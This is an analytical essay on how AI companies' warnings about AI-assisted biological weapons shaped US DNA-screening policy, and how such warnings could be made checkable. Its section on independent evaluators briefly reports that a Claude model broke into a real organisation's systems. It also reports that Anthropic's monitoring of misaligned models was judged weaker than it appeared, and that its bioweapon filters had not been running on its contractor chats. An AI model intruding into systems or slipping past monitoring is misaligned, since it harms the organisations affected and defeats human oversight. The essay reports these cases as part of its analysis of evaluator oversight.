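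The signatories had asked Congress to "act this session". On 12 November, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan urged the sponsors to merge S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. By then, even strong supporters of the measure had moved their target past the letter's deadline. The annual defence bill often carries smaller measures into law, but it looked like a poor alternative because the main biotechnology provisions that NSCEB highlighted from it in August did not include a screening mandate.

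### The White House goes part of the way

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. Scientists who receive federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier has to use screening software that NIST has verified, check its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A scientist who ignores the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

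The Biden administration's 2024 framework also made screening a condition of federal funding, but relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. NIST will test them under the new policy. Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer who signed the letter, considers this real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of a *Science* report.

Other experts quoted there were more reserved. Esvelt welcomed the policy but found some of its wording vague and thought it would create a lot of work for universities' biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins called screening one tool among many and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic. Both also pointed to technical gaps.

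The largest gap is that a company or individual who takes no federal money can still legally buy from a supplier that doesn't screen, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to start screening. A later president could also withdraw the policy, and NIST has to do its part only if it has the funds, which Endy doubted it would get.

### Why this request is easier to judge

A senator who reads the June letter has to decide only whether screening is worth its cost, and doesn't need a view on whether AI may soon help terrorists, a question on which experts' estimates differ by a factor of hundreds. The letter specifies who should act, what they should do and by when, so anyone can check whether they did it. OpenAI's earlier post, from June 2025, was much vaguer about screening.

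Outsiders can also measure the results. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists the 2030 targets set by Sentinel Bio, a non-profit funder whose co-founders signed the letter. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify worrying sequences in realistic tests. Legitimate customers should still be able to buy DNA cheaply and easily. Tests could show, without waiting for an attack, that the policy had failed by its supporters' own standard, for example if only half of suppliers caught the sequences in 2030.

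It is much harder to tell whether screening prevents attacks, because attacks are so rare. The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues estimated only the combined effect of screening and stronger safeguards on AI models. Monrad and colleagues, who are campaigning for screening, concede that new techniques, some of them based on AI, could make it "less robust than we previously hoped", and say they would then put their money elsewhere.

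### The 2023 executive order

The screening requirement first became federal policy through an order about AI that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, three months after Amodei had warned the Senate about biological weapons. The order told federal agencies to make screening a condition of research funding. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *For Customers* traces the 2024 screening framework directly to this order.

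Biden's order also required developers to tell the government about their most powerful models and the results of their safety tests. The requirement started at 10²⁶ computing operations for most models, but at 10²³, a thousandth of that, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The lower threshold shows that officials took biological misuse seriously enough to write a separate rule for it.

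Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the reporting duties ended with it. The screening framework lasted a few months longer. On 5 May 2025 Trump signed a new order on the safety of biological research, concerned mainly with experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous, and it gave agencies 90 days to revise or replace the framework. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department's page on the subject, then said only that a new version was coming. The new version was released 15 months after the 90-day deadline.

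Screening of synthetic DNA survived a change of president by moving from an executive order about AI to one about laboratories. Many Republicans suspected that risky research had caused the Covid-19 pandemic, so they could support controls on synthetic DNA without accepting anything that Biden or the AI companies had said about chatbots. The reporting duties had no second group of supporters with reasons unrelated to AI.

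### California's attempt, 2024

SB 1047 went further than any federal measure. State senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm". The bill's definition of critical harm began with the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that caused mass casualties.

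The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. A court would therefore have had to decide how much extra help a model had given, which researchers have found hard to measure even in controlled trials.

The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost. He argued that this might give the public a "false sense of security" about smaller, specialised models that could be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about what AI systems can do.

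The point about small models is a good one for biology, where a specialised model can be far cheaper to train than a chatbot. It is a less convincing reason for having no rule at all, since the bill could have covered large models first. Most of the large developers, investors and several Democrats in Congress had also put pressure on Newsom, and it is unclear from his message how much that influenced him. A year later he signed SB 53, which still addresses weapons risks but mainly requires companies to disclose what they are doing.

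### The calls to slow down

The Trump administration has been more receptive to warnings about biology than to warnings about AI in general. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported DNA screening. A White House policy on high-risk biological research, issued in the summer of 2026, calls for monitoring the dangers of AI, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Officials wanted that policy for other reasons and added AI to it. Jay Bhattacharya, who directs the National Institutes of Health, wrote in a newspaper article that its principles concerned dangerous experiments, monitoring and accountability in research.

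The response to September's call for slower AI development was much less favorable. Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to go further than the companies, proposing a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced development until a federal body was in place to regulate it. They announced their proposal the week before Jacob Coxon's resignation set off the September alarm, so the alarm cannot have prompted it.

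After Anthropic published its biology cases, Casar also called on Congress to ban catastrophic uses of AI such as creating biological weapons, Common Dreams reported. In 1989, Congress made developing biological weapons a crime punishable by up to life in prison, and this applies whether or not the person uses a chatbot. A new ban on users would therefore change little. There is much less law on what AI developers and DNA suppliers must do to stop people from making these weapons.

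Amodei's more detailed proposals of November fared no better in their first weeks. David Sacks attacked them as a burden on small companies, and by early December Congress had passed no law in response to either call. Congress had little time to legislate, and the November elections took up part of it. Still, the contrast with the screening policy is striking, because the same administration issued that policy less than two months after rejecting a slowdown.

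### What voters say they want

The public is more willing than the government to see the government act. The joint polling centre of the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, released its own survey on 8 October 2026. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 27% of adults thought the pace about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, Trump's reason for opposing a slowdown.

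Data for Progress, a progressive polling and policy organisation, found in September that 68% of likely voters supported the Sanders and Casar proposal. Common Dreams, a progressive outlet, reported the poll without saying who commissioned it. Support for a proposal depends heavily on how the pollster describes it, and a question that also gave the arguments against a ban might have produced a lower figure. But the result is consistent with that of AP-NORC, which has no stake in the proposal.

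Neither figure is about weapons. People who want AI under human control may be thinking of runaway machines, and AP-NORC's respondents cared just as much about protecting workers. The polls also put little pressure on any one politician. Although 67% disapproved of Trump's record on AI, few people thought either party was better at handling it. AI was still a low priority for most voters in June, so legislators run little risk by ignoring even popular requests about it.

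### How much did the warnings matter?

Nucleic acid screening would probably exist in some form without any warning from an AI company. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes it as the product of reactive steps by government and industry that began with the synthetic poliovirus of 2002, two decades before ChatGPT. Hopkins attributes its recent political momentum to national security concerns in both parties, support from the industry, and biosecurity incidents. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology partly inspired Cotton and Klobuchar's bill, according to *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026).

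But AI did change the timing. Screening had been voluntary for 14 years when an order about AI made it a condition of federal funding. Supporters of S. 3741 also cited the fear that AI lowers barriers for attackers in arguing for the bill. The warnings seem to have given officials a reason to do now what specialists had recommended for years. The June letter in particular is harder to credit with the November policy, because Trump had ordered that policy 13 months before the letter appeared. The letter may have helped get the overdue policy finished, but there is no public evidence either way.

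SB 1047 and the slowdown both failed, though the warnings behind them were at least as loud. A better explanation than vagueness or poor preparation is that they would have restricted some of the richest companies in the world, most of which fought SB 1047. Screening puts a modest burden on a small industry whose leaders had asked for it. Vagueness and poor preparation don't fit SB 1047 well, since it was a detailed bill that had passed both houses. Still, with so few cases, nobody can separate the effect of a well-made request from that of weak opposition. The test will come if Congress takes up a precise weapons rule that AI developers would have to pay for themselves.

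## What would make a warning easier to check and act on?

A weapons warning is easier to check if it includes a probability, a date and a description of what result would prove it wrong. It is easier to act on if it includes a specific request to a particular person or organisation. The research behind some of these features is stronger than behind others.

### Numbers or words?

People disagree about what words such as "likely" mean. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* gives the example of one person who takes "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50% and another who takes it to mean at least 75%. Official definitions also differ: according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66% to 100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, but 60% to 90% for NATO.

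The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested whether the IPCC's definitions of probability terms help readers. In a 2009 study, 223 volunteers read sentences from an IPCC report and estimated the probability each one expressed. Some could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw the percentages inside the sentences. A 2014 study extended this work to 24 countries. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, people's answers often did not match the official meanings, and the table helped only slightly. People took high probabilities to be lower than the IPCC intended, and low ones to be higher. Putting the percentages next to the words worked better than the table.

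A company that calls an attack "very unlikely" may frighten people more than it means to. The headings of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* rate claims about misalignment as "somewhat unlikely", "unlikely" or "very unlikely", and few readers could say how far apart these are. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, describes the report's section on chemical and biological weapons as even less formal.

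A warning is easier to check if two people could bet on it and later agree who had won. They couldn't settle a bet on "Upcoming models may help novices," because almost any outcome fits that statement.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Companies may worry that people will trust them less if they admit how little they know. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested whether stating uncertainty lowers trust, using four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, people read about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that the true number could be somewhat higher or lower.

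The table gives the average effects across the four experiments, in standard deviations, compared with giving only the figure.

| Effect on | Adding a range | Adding a sentence in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Giving a range barely reduced trust in the source, while the vague sentence reduced it a little. Adding only the word "estimated" had no clear effect, and people did not notice that the number was uncertain. In the experiment on migration, people's views on immigration affected how much they trusted the figure, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

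The researchers also ran a test on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Showing a range around the unemployment rate did not significantly reduce trust in the number or in the statisticians. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results for Covid-19 figures with 10,519 people, although trust in the number may have fallen slightly.

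These studies used measured facts and fairly narrow ranges. Forecasts of a biological attack can differ by a factor of 200, and people may react differently to a range that wide. Evidence from medicine is less encouraging. *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* cites research in which ranges for health risks reduced people's understanding and made the source seem less credible. Still, it is reasonable to trust a number somewhat less if it is uncertain.

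### Objections and requests

In an experiment that Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis published in 1953, students heard a recorded radio programme arguing that the Soviet Union could not make large numbers of atomic bombs for at least five years. One version gave only the supporting arguments, and the other also gave the main arguments against. Both versions were about equally persuasive at first. A week later, some students heard a programme that argued the opposite. Among these students, the one-sided version lost nearly all its effect, while the two-sided version kept most of it.

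In 1999 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe combined more than 100 studies comparing one-sided messages with messages that also raised objections. Messages that raised objections were slightly more persuasive than one-sided ones if they answered the objections, and slightly less persuasive if they didn't. People who follow AI will soon hear that a warning is marketing or that laboratory trials found little effect, so a developer has good reason to answer these objections in the warning itself.

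A warning that presents both sides can still be wrong, so readers should check whether it includes the best evidence against its claim. For example, a warning about beginners is incomplete if it cites test scores but leaves out the Active Site trial.

People also respond better to a frightening message that tells them what they can do. A warning should make a request as specific as the one in the June 2026 letter on DNA screening. Ideally, the requested action would be worthwhile even if the warning turned out to be wrong, as screening would be.

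### What would prove it wrong?

A developer should say before a test what result would make it withdraw a warning. It should also report when it tests for a dangerous ability and does not find it. If a company runs 20 independent tests on a harmless model, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64% (1 − 0.95^20). If the company publicised only one alarming result, readers would not know about the other 19 tests. Medical researchers reduce this problem by registering trials in advance, and Active Site did the same.

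A series of forecasts is easier to judge than a single one. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. A developer whose average score over many forecasts was above 0.25 would have done better by giving every event a 50% chance.

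### Checking what the public cannot see

Some evidence must stay secret because it could help an attacker. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Amodei attributed Anthropic's strong biological safeguards partly to "concerning results in bio uplift trials", without saying what the results were.

Claims about safeguards can be just as hard to check. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that, until April 2026, the classifiers it had announced in May 2025 had not run on any traffic through the platforms it used to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The public could not have learned this from the original announcement.

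**Government institutes** can examine AI companies' confidential material. OpenAI works with the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Governments also have classified knowledge that companies lack, which is especially useful for assessing warnings about nuclear weapons. But companies have mostly given institutes access voluntarily, and an institute that criticises them harshly may fear losing it.

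More than 100 experts contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, mainly by reviewing published research. They could judge whether a company's public claims fitted that research, but not whether its secret results were sound.

**Independent evaluators** can examine evidence that a company doesn't publish. METR, a non-profit, has published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In October 2026, its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited abilities rather than because its safeguards were strong. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public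 version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared, so people who read only that version could have been too reassured.

METR has disagreed with Anthropic more than once. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, about the February 2026 report, METR said the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, METR agreed that the risk had been low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

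Outside review can also help before the reviewers reach any conclusion. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while collecting records for METR, the company's staff found a set that their own search had missed. Those records led them to a fourth case in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

None of these METR reviews covered weapons. Checking a biological claim requires different expertise, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

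### How independent are the evaluators?

A company that grants access can usually restrict or withdraw it. For the October review, METR saw only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing. Under an arrangement announced that month, six METR employees received access similar to that of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic gave up its veto and limited redactions to a few categories, such as customer data and model architecture. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

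Redactions seriously limited what readers could check in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe what was missing. But it said much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers had to rely on METR's judgement on points where experts might disagree.

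*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. METR has a small staff, some of whom have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and its office building also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a company could not audit it. METR disclosed the ties itself, and its reviews show that it is willing to criticise Anthropic, but neither fact makes it independent in the way a regulator with legal powers would be.

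Financial ties can create similar problems. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially. One of its evaluators, Accenture, is also a business partner that helps other companies adopt Claude. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the company and the evaluator. Cotra was writing about loss of control over AI. Evaluators would have to withhold more about biological weapons, but could still publish their methods, the number of participants and the size of any effect.

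### OpenAI's June 2025 warning, rewritten

OpenAI's post gave no date or probability and made only loose requests. A checkable version might have read as follows. **All the forecasts, deadlines and promises in it are invented for illustration.**

> We think there is a 60% chance that, by 30 June 2026, one of our models will at least double the share of beginners who can complete a set of harmless laboratory tasks, compared with beginners who have the internet but no AI. We put the chance that someone uses AI in a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people by the end of 2030 at about 0.5%, though it could reasonably be anywhere from 0.05% to 3%. These figures are our judgement. Our o3 model beats most virologists on a written test, but trials of older models found no clear improvement in attack plans, and an attacker would still need a laboratory and materials. We will pay for a trial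 with 400 beginners, and a university will design it and publish the results by 30 June 2026. If the results rule out a doubling, we will announce within 30 days that the tested model does not have the ability we feared. If they leave the question open, we will say so. We will release a model with this ability only if outside testers, given 1,000 hours, find no general way past its safeguards. We ask Congress to require all US suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers by 30 June 2026. If you live in the United States, you can ask your representative to support this. We are withholding some results that could help an attacker, but a government institute has seen them and will publish its opinion on whether they support this warning.

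The trial needs 400 people because smaller trials are often inconclusive. If 10% of beginners succeed without AI, a trial needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20%. If 20 people in each group succeeded, the success rate with AI would plausibly be between about 0.6 and 1.8 times the rate without it, which would rule out a doubling.

The Active Site trial gives some idea of how this version would have fared. It could not rule out a doubling, so OpenAI would have had to say that the question was still open. Congress did not pass a screening law by the deadline, so anyone could have seen that this request had failed.

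The estimate for 2030 is much harder to check, because a few years without an attack would prove little. It is still useful because readers could compare OpenAI's view with those of other experts. The trial is also limited because harmless tasks are only a stand-in for making a weapon, and rewording the warning wouldn't change that.

### Objections to a more precise warning

Numbers can make a warning seem more precise than it is. *Verbal probabilities* reports that many organisations prefer words because numbers can give an "illusion of rigor". Readers may mistake an estimate of 0.5% for a measurement, and headlines will probably leave out the range. People may also ignore a small number, as some students did in the road-salting experiments. These are real drawbacks, but vague words hide the same uncertainty, and nobody can later score them against what happened. A company with no basis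 for even a wide range should say so, and could still give a date and a test.

Lawyers will often advise a company to leave probability estimates out of its warnings, because after an attack victims' lawyers could quote an estimate to show that the company knew of the danger. The company might also fear SB 53's ban on misleading statements, despite the exception for good faith. But omitting the estimate protects the company less than it seems to, because saying "we cannot rule it out" already shows that the company had foreseen the danger. US securities law protects some forecasts by listed companies, but only against certain claims by investors. Legislators could reduce the problem by extending protection to honest probability estimates.

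**Help to attackers.** If a developer published that a particular model doubles beginners' success, attackers would learn which model to try. The developer could delay the result until its safeguards were working, or give only a broad range for the effect. If it announced only reassuring results, attackers could take its silence about a model as a sign that the model was dangerous. It could avoid this by publishing something about every model on a fixed schedule.
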